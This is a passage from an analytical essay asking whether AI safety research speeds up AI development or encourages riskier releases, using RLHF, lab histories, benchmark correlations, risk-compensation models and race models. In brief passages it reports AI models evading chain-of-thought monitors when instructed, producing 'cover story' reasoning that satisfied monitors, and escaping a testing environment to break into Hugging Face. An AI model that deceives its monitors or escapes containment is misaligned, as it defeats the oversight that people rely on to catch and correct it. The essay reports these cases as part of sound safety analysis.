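| Yearly growth in investment | 2% more investment | 5% more investment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| 65% | 2.1 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 200% | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

The effect is smaller when investment is growing fast, because the world would soon reach the higher level anyway. If half of all progress comes from things that money doesn't affect, these figures halve. With investment doubling every year, that leaves 0.7 to 1.8 weeks, which is close to Christiano's estimate.

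Later investment supports parts of both views. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at $189 billion for 2023. This leaves out most of what companies spend internally, so Habryka's guess at the total was reasonable. The Index's figure was about a fifth lower than in 2022, but funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on), the kind that worried him, rose roughly eightfold to $25 billion.

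The big increase came after 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported spending roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, about the same as the year before, and roughly $410 billion in 2025, though not all of that was for AI. Spending therefore grew by about 65% a year, for which the model gives two to five weeks, or about half that if money accounts for only half of progress. By this estimate, Christiano's figure may be a little low, but not badly wrong.

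His weakest assumption is probably that ChatGPT added a fixed few per cent to investment, because ChatGPT may have helped to start the boom. If it caused a tenth of the rise between 2023 and 2025, it added about $26 billion to spending in 2025, an increase of about 7%. In the model, that corresponds to about seven weeks. But nobody has a good way to measure ChatGPT's share of the boom.

If Christiano was right, releasing ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks at most. He thought the public would have realised how good the models were by the time OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* had also reported in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. The 15-week limit doesn't apply to the effect of training models with human feedback, because GPT-4 was trained that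 way too.

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, so his figures imply that the technique sped up AI development by at least four to eight weeks. On McAleese's guess about the value of time, this would add 0.08 to 0.15 percentage points of risk. The few days that Christiano attributed to his own work would add about 0.01. To break even, human feedback would have to lower the risk by as much in other ways. That is a small reduction to expect from a method that nearly every chatbot now uses, but nobody seems to have estimated its benefit carefully, and people who think it only hides problems would put the benefit at zero or below.

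### The safety team that scaled up language models

Christiano thought the better argument against the safety community's record was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models in the first place.

In December 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, released a recorded conversation among its co-founders. Dario Amodei, who had earlier started a safety team at OpenAI, said that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the safety team had also worked on scaling because it wanted to forecast AI trends, which would help people take safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

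The forecasts were very influential. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve smoothly and predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. This gave anyone with enough money a reason to train a bigger model. GPT-3 followed a few months later, with Amodei among its senior authors. A commenter on the founders' conversation called this perhaps the most dramatic case ever of a forecast affecting the outcome.

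The founders' account is good evidence of why they did the work, but it doesn't establish that large language models would have come much later without them. Some popular versions of the story are also exaggerated, as Christiano pointed out. Google researchers doing ordinary language research invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced the approach behind the GPT series with no connection to alignment. Other companies were also building larger models. Google had one with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020.

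GPT-3 was still ten times the size of Microsoft's model. Microsoft and Nvidia overtook it with a joint model in October 2021, but by then they had GPT-3 to copy. If the safety team had stayed out of scaling, a model like GPT-3 might have arrived a year or two later. That wouldn't have delayed superintelligent AI by as much, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving and later spending would have made up some of the lost time. But by McAleese's guess, even a net delay of three months would be worth a quarter of a point, more than the highest estimate above for human feedback.

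### Companies that grew out of safety concerns

Concern about AI safety also helped create some of the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the following year that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. According to the reporter Cade Metz, Yudkowsky had introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a conference organised by the institute that later became MIRI. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first major backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear advanced AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

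It is much less clear what would have happened without these introductions. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by helping DeepMind raise money when hardly any investors took the idea seriously, though Altman may have been teasing. Hassabis was already a successful games designer, and Google paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind in 2014, so the company might have found other backers within a few years.

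OpenAI was partly a response to Google's purchase. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email that later came out in court, he told Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. OpenAI later said it had raised roughly $135 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total.

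OpenAI could probably have replaced the $30 million, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The effect of OpenAI's founding is harder to dismiss. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely, and it might have kept waiting without a rival. If so, fear of AI considerably sped up its development. But Altman and Musk were ambitious and had more than one reason to start an AI company, and quite possibly they or others would have started one even without that fear.

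Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to work on AI risk, led the $580 million second round, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied about $500 million of it. So people who wanted to make AI safer provided most of the company's first $700 million.

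Anthropic has a serious defence. Its leaders expect others to build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and they think a careful company at the front can do safety research on the strongest models and set standards for the industry. Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. Anthropic also says it held back an early version of Claude in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up the race.

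An estimate of how much Anthropic sped up AI should not count everything the company has built, because its founders would presumably have done much of the same technical work if they had stayed at OpenAI. But the split did add another strong competitor, which probably made all the companies move faster. Tallinn has said that he had mixed feelings about the investment for this reason.

Mechanize is a stranger case, because its founders don't think faster AI development is worse. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced the company in April 2025, with the goal of automating all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. They have argued that full automation is coming whatever anyone does, and that achieving it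 sooner will make people richer and healthier sooner.

Habryka said the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. Epoch clearly gave the founders experience and some reputation, and it may have helped them meet investors. But they were capable people who could have built similar careers elsewhere, and other companies were already selling training environments to AI developers. Epoch's donors probably didn't change the speed of AI much in this way, but they paid for several years of work by people who then set out to do what many of those donors feared.

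### Safety scores that follow capabilities

Famous techniques and companies can't show how often safety work speeds up AI development, because people remember the ones that mattered. A broader check is whether researchers' safety tests measure something other than capabilities.

Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for many benchmarks, or standard tests, in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to hold conversations. They gave each model a capabilities score, which was an average of its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to spread the models out as much as possible. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation between two rankings can range from −100%, when one is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.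 For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 68% on average.

The table gives some of their results for chat models. They scored every benchmark so that higher is safer.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
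| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed general capabilities. A company can raise its score on these by training a larger model, and then describe the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, one of the team, had earlier proposed the X-Risk Sheet, a checklist for applying the same concern to research projects. The team also found it hard to predict from plausible arguments which benchmarks would follow capabilities,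 so argument alone is unlikely to establish that a safety project has no effect on capabilities.

One reader objected that a correlation across models doesn't show what causes what. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. A member of the team agreed that the correlations aren't definite evidence about causes and could change with a different set of models. He still thought they were a useful first guess at which safety problems will shrink as models grow and which will remain.

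Even if greater capability does cause better safety scores, this study doesn't show that safety work causes greater capability. Whether it does depends on what researchers choose to do. A team judged by its TruthfulQA score can improve that score by making its model better at everything, so some work called safety research may be ordinary capabilities research.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of the analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models did worse. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful or harmless requests were an exception. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. But a test's format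 often mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to measure.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, how closely safety scores track general capability depends on the choice of score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks. In one, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Overall accuracy on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so some of their figures might also shift with a larger sample.

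Other researchers report that safety sometimes gets worse as capability grows. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds early evidence in several of them that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. Some of this follows almost automatically from how safety is defined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 could be judged less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

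The nonprofit could use these methods to test whether adding its toolkit to a model raises the model's scores on capability benchmarks as well as on rule-following. This would detect a toolkit that directly makes models smarter, but it might have missed a speedup from training on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which was trained this way, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, and they had to adjust the training to win back most of the loss. If human feedback sped up AI development, it did so because people wanted to use the resulting models, and ordinary capability benchmarks don't measure that demand.

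## Safety work that makes developers readier to take risks

A driver wearing a seat belt is more likely to survive a crash, so she may drive a little faster. Taking more risk because a protective measure makes an activity seem safer is called risk compensation. An AI company that has a safety technique might likewise release a system it would otherwise have kept back. The technique could then raise the risk even if it did nothing to speed up research.

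Economists have argued about seat belts for fifty years. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that the United States began requiring in new cars in the 1960s. He found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, and concluded that riskier driving had fully offset the equipment's benefit, leaving total road deaths no lower.

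Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), including how many people wore belts in each American state. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed. They also looked at deaths among people outside the car, who gain nothing from a driver's belt and would suffer if belts made drivers careless. They found no significant sign of this. Their study is more convincing, so drivers probably don't compensate much for wearing belts by driving less carefully.

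AI companies may not respond to safety measures the way drivers do, though. A reckless driver risks her own life, while a company that releases a dangerous system puts everyone at risk. Drivers also adjust their speed by small amounts, whereas a company often has to decide simply whether to release a system.

### The release threshold

Suppose a company will release a powerful system only if it believes the chance of a resulting catastrophe is below 15%. (A company this tolerant would be alarming, but large numbers make the example easier to follow.) The company estimates the chance at 30%, so it holds the system back. Safety researchers then bring the chance down to 12%, and the company releases it.

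Whether the research did net harm depends on what the company would have done without it. It might have released the system anyway, because a rival forced its hand or a new chief executive was less patient. If the chance of that was q, and if we ignore anything that happens later, the risk without the research was 30% × q. The research does net harm if

0.30 × q < 0.12, which means q < 40%.

| Chance of release without the research | Risk without it | Risk with it | Offset ratio |
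|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 12% | 12% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 21% | 12% | 0.3 |

Research that brings a system's risk below the limit a company will accept does net harm unless the company was likely enough to release the system anyway. The break-even chance of release is the new risk divided by the old one, so a small improvement that crosses the limit is worse than a large one. For example, research that cuts the risk from 16% to 14% does net harm unless the company was already at least 87.5% likely to release the system.

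Most small improvements don't move the estimate across the limit. Suppose the company's estimate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 30%. Half the time it is below 15% and the company would have released the system anyway, so a one-point improvement lowers the overall risk by about half a point. One time in thirty the estimate is between 15% and 16%, and the improvement causes a release with a risk of about 14.5%, which adds about half a point (14.5/30) to the overall risk. The two effects cancel, so compensation is complete, as Peltzman thought it was for cars. If most estimates fell well below the limit, most of the benefit would remain.

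These calculations assume that a system does no harm if the company holds it back. More often, the company or a rival will release something similar later. Suppose the later release would carry a 10% risk and the early release would replace it. Waiting then lowers the risk by only two percentage points, and the research does net harm only if q is below 10%. If the later release would carry a risk of more than 12%, perhaps because a careless rival released first, the research lowers the risk whatever q is. The case against the research therefore depends on how much people would use the extra time to reduce the risk.

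Safety work does harm in this way only if the company also sets its risk limit too high for the world as a whole or underestimates the risk. Otherwise, any release it approved would be worth the risk. The essay with the hypothetical household robot that kills babies gives reasons to expect both errors. The people who decide on a release don't bear most of the losses from a catastrophe, so they will tolerate too much risk. They will probably also have seen few serious accidents with earlier systems, so they may underestimate the danger.

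That essay argues that the prospects are worst if safety is both hard and all-or-nothing, because research then makes weak systems fit to sell without making strong ones safe. If a partly aligned system would do less damage than an unaligned one, each bit of research has some value even when it hastens a release. The essay also predicts that companies will do much of the practical work themselves, such as stopping a chatbot from making racist remarks, so an outsider who does it for them does little good or harm.

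### Whether perceived risk holds releases back

This matters only if companies do hold systems back because they seem dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, less than two and a half years after publishing it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version had no such pledge, partly because the company saw no sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. If a company can drop a limit under pressure, q is high, which makes the safety researcher's offset ratio more favorable but is otherwise bad.

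OpenAI's release of its Astra model followed the threshold story quite closely. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own rules. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating but judged that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

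Under OpenAI's rules, Astra could not have been released without those safeguards, so safety work made the release possible. That doesn't show that the work did net harm, because the safeguards gave real protection and OpenAI might have found a way to release Astra without them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the rules. It also reports that Anthropic had just argued, in a 186-page document, that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out there. Anthropic's argument is consistent with risk compensation, but a company with effective safeguards would argue the same thing.

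Anthropic had also changed its mind about releasing a model. It had let only a few organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described it as a model "that we've made safe for general use".

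The best evidence that perceived risk still holds some models back is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that cost it money.

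So there seems to be something like a threshold, and a breakthrough in controlling these models would probably lead to their release. It is unclear how firm the threshold is. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. If they are right, q is high and better safeguards are mostly beneficial.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the danger either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an exploratory model that Anthropic did not intend to release but used heavily for coding and for generating data. A spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If internal use alone carried a 4% risk in the invented example, the break-even value of q would fall from 40% to about 31%, because holding the system back would reduce the risk by less.

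### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, which makes them unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. They may well allow deployment despite an unsolved illegible problem, meaning one that is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value because it brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

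Suppose that 20 of the invented company's 30 points of risk come from problems its leaders can see and 10 from problems they can't. Researchers cut the visible part to 2 points. The leaders now believe the risk is 2% and release the system with a false sense of security. The true risk is 12%, and most of it comes from problems that nobody in charge is looking for.

Research that cut the hidden part from 10 points to 5 would not have this drawback, since the leaders never counted those points and would not change their decision. Convincing them that the hidden problems exist would raise their estimate and make them more cautious. Dai therefore thought that making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it. He also noticed that once researchers have persuaded everyone that their problem is real, further work on it may start to do harm, so they should consider moving to another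 problem.

Several readers objected that leaders don't stop for visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument could be restated in terms of whatever problems do delay deployment. He suggested that for most AI companies these include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to exterminate humanity.

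The restated argument holds, but it applies to far less safety work. Astra's hacking ability delayed its release, so by Dai's reasoning the work on safeguards against hacking brought deployment closer. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder than its predecessor to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. Anyone who read the announcement could see the monitoring problem, but solving it would not have brought the release forward by much. Dai's objection therefore does not apply to research on problems like this one.

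Monitoring a model's reasoning may also create a false sense of security. Sources told Mills that some of the most advanced internal models produced "cover story" reasoning that satisfied human monitors. A company that finds nothing wrong in such reasoning will lower its estimate of the risk even though the risk hasn't changed, so monitoring that misleads its users is worse than monitoring that obviously doesn't work.

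Another reader distrusted arguments that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly, and thought it better to deal with the bad response. Dai replied that the same reasoning would excuse work on capabilities, because a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. This reply seems fair, since anyone who objects to capabilities research because of what companies will do with it must also consider what they will do with safety research.

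Dai had begun by wondering why he felt uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One critic thought a mediocre document describing how a model should behave was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic delay the model, so if Carlsmith improved the document, dangerous AI would arrive at the same time but with better values. The critic also argued that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then test their ideas on real systems. Christiano had likewise defended human feedback as a step towards harder problems. Dai asked in reply whether any less visible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

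Research on visible problems can also give leaders a reason to wait, for example if published results show that every new defence against misuse fails within weeks. Dai's argument is about research that succeeds or seems to succeed.

### When only careful companies adopt the measures

In the cases so far, a safety measure makes a company bolder. A safety measure could also do harm by slowing down a careful company. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

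The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes one way this could happen. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) It assumes that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, and that reckless companies develop AI faster than cautious ones and are more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that, without strong political pressure, cautious companies will adopt more of the measures safety researchers recommend than reckless ones will. Each new measure would then slow the cautious companies further, while the reckless ones pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next generation.

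The post compares three futures. Strong safety research with weak policy is the worst, because the reckless companies end up far ahead. Weak research with weak policy is mediocre, because the cautious companies stay close enough to take the lead with a little luck. Strong research with strong policy is good, because everyone has to adopt the safety measures. The post recommends putting more money and people into policy work, ideally without cutting research.

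Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build the decisive system first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one does and 15% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 10%. A new safety measure cuts the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down. If its chance of being first falls from 50% to 30%, the overall risk rises to 11.4%. If its chance falls only to 45%, the overall risk drops to 9.6%. The measure does net harm if it lowers the careful company's chance of being first below about 42%, a drop of more than about eight percentage points.

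There is some evidence that caution loses developers business. When Anthropic refused certain military uses of its models in early 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours later. Anthropic used a version of the argument to defend dropping its pledge to pause. It wrote in its new policy that if one company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

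But Anthropic hasn't fallen behind. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had tested and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company, so this is hard to reconcile with the second premise. It may have kept up by becoming less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic had cut back some safeguards after customers complained that its models refused too much, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. But that explanation would also weaken the argument. If careful companies abandon measures that slow them down too much, the measures don't put reckless companies ahead, though they do less good than their inventors hoped.

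Which developers count as cautious or reckless can also change. In August, OpenAI paused some work while Anthropic said it had no need to. The premises may fit smaller or less scrupulous developers better than these two.

The post lists several ways its argument could be wrong. Even the worst companies might adopt some safety research, customers might prefer suppliers they trust, and a reckless company might suffer an accident that sets it back. The first is clearly true of techniques that improve products, such as training from human feedback. Uneven adoption is mainly a danger with measures that take money or time and bring no commercial return, such as long tests before a model's release. Laws requiring such tests would remove most of the problem, a point also made in the post.

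### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't save her, so anyone who hands it to her is exchanging a few broken bones for a likely death. The three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

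1. A serious AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle. The reasoning seems sound, but few people will accept the conclusion, so they invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't oppose all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel is fine because a clean scalpel doesn't later become more dangerous.

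"Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose that without safety work, an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and that a failure after years of safety work would kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the safety work is a terrible mistake. If the safety work reduces the chance of that failure to 0.5%, the expected toll is 5,000 and the work is worth doing. The break-even chance is 1%. The argument therefore doesn't require the later failure to be certain, but someone has to compare how fast the potential death toll grows with how fast the chance of failure shrinks.

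They call the first reply Optimism. Optimists reject premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while doing damage does not. For example, hitting a bullseye a tenth the size can be more than ten times as hard, but anyone can break a window with a dart. They think using AI to improve safety would not help enough, because the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate and a brief reversal could be disastrous. These arguments give good reason to expect perfect safety to be out of reach for a long time, but less reason to call failure certain.

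Mitigation, the second reply, accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. If this works, greater power need not make a failure worse, so premise 2 is false. The philosophers reply that limiting damage has the same weaknesses as preventing failure, and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible. They also argue that mitigation may spread out the possible dates of failure, which is harmful if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if the damage equals the square of the number of years passed, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 has the same average date but does 34 units on average.

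They concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", because the handles would help the climber go up and also let her catch herself as she fell. Many real safety measures are more like handles than chalk. For instance, OpenAI added monitoring to Astra both to make the model fit for release and to stop an unauthorised action once it has started.

Supporters of the third reply, Holism, think it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Some hope that a bad early failure will teach people to prevent later ones. The philosophers answer that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the philosophers regard as a gamble based on very speculative calculations.

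A third group of holists has an example that is harder to answer. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the one on the town, which is fifteen times as deadly. Obviously you should still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is like this. An early disaster might frighten people into preventing a later one, and safe-looking AI might attract money that brings the final disaster sooner. Both answers are reasonable. They also concede that the total damage over time is what matters, and premise 3 doesn't address that.

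The climber example is mainly a reminder that a small early failure could be valuable, but only if people respond by stopping or proceeding more carefully. A mild test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, so this was far below the philosophers' definition of a failure. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its security, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. If companies respond to small failures by strengthening their protections and then continuing, withholding safety measures beforehand mostly adds harm.

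### Races between rivals

A company's limit may depend on what its competitors do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, presents a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Both states learn over time, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk. The model counts a disaster as a harm of 1 to each state and losing the race as a harm between 0 and 1, which measures the enmity between them.

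In one of their examples, one state starts ahead, enmity is 0.3, and each use of the cautious version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If each use of the powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the cautious version if they draw level. If that risk is between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both deploy the powerful version if they draw level. If it is below 17%, each state always deploys the most powerful version it has.

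Safety research that takes the technology past one of these points makes the total risk jump. In the same example, if two states are level and both deploy the cautious version because they fear the powerful one, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9%. When research lowers the risk of the powerful version to just under 20% and both states switch to it, that chance rises to about 21%. Further research lowers it again, but until the risk of each use falls to about 8%, the added danger from switching more than cancels the safety gain.

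Stafford and colleagues proved a general version of this result for evenly matched rivals, under certain conditions on the safety and effectiveness of the cautious version. The result also held when they added more racers, or let a disaster hurt only the state that caused it. Greater enmity never lowered the total risk in the model, but it made safety research less likely to backfire, because bitter enemies were already using the powerful version. They suggested that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until the results could reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states would choose it instead. They did not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

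States in the model know exactly how risky each version is, which produces the sharp jumps. Real developers have only rough estimates, so their switching points are less sharp and a given piece of research is less likely to make any of them switch. But the general pattern also appears in other models. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the danger of a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their result as allowing an endless race when risk is low and ruling out racing when it is high. Making AI safer could therefore start a race that fear of a disaster had prevented.

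People may respond to risk less than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Unsafe choices were less common when the personal risk was very high, but still occurred. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict their later choices after controlling for their position in the race and what had happened so far. If developers are like these volunteers, and choose unsafe development mainly because a rival is ahead, a modest improvement in safety won't make them much more reckless. Compensation would then be partial, as it seems to be for drivers, and most of the benefit would remain.

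## Safety work that lowers one danger and raises another

A safety measure may leave the world worse off even if it doesn't speed up AI development or make anyone bolder, because advanced AI could go badly in more than one way. AI systems might escape human control, or a small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power. Many measures that make an escape less likely make a power grab more likely.

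Survival odds measure only the chance of avoiding extinction and the permanent loss of human control. A dictator whose AI does everything he wants hasn't lost control of it, so his rule needn't lower the survival odds. A project could therefore meet the validity condition for survival odds, with every path positive, and still do harm by making such a dictatorship more likely.

### Few hands or many

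Suppose a government licenses only two companies to train the most powerful models. Inspectors then have two companies to watch instead of twenty, and the two can more easily agree to slow down. But whoever controls either company has a technology that almost nobody else can match.

Rob Wiblin described this problem in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast he hosts for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He said that to guard against misaligned AI, one usually wants fewer projects and more control over computing power, but to guard against a power grab, one wants to spread AI as widely as possible. He thought both worries were legitimate and didn't know the solution.

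Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, talked to 80,000 Hours about the same problem in November 2025. She said that some people who fear extinction think it helps to have only a few AI companies, because they can coordinate better and are easier for an outside body to regulate. She asked, "Then what?" If the world avoids the worst outcomes, she argued, a very small number of people will hold an incredibly powerful technology, and history suggests that this turns out badly for everyone else.

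Spreading power has the opposite drawbacks, because it lets more companies race each other and more people misuse what those companies build. If every holder of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk is about 2% with two holders and about 18% with twenty. Some developers still lean towards wide access. OpenAI, which also has a commercial interest in selling its products widely, says it believes that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

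Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions and choosing between them once it is clearer which threat is bigger. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that year, disliked the idea because he thought giving a government such an option could do harm. A nonprofit that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but a government's new powers may pass to people with quite different goals.

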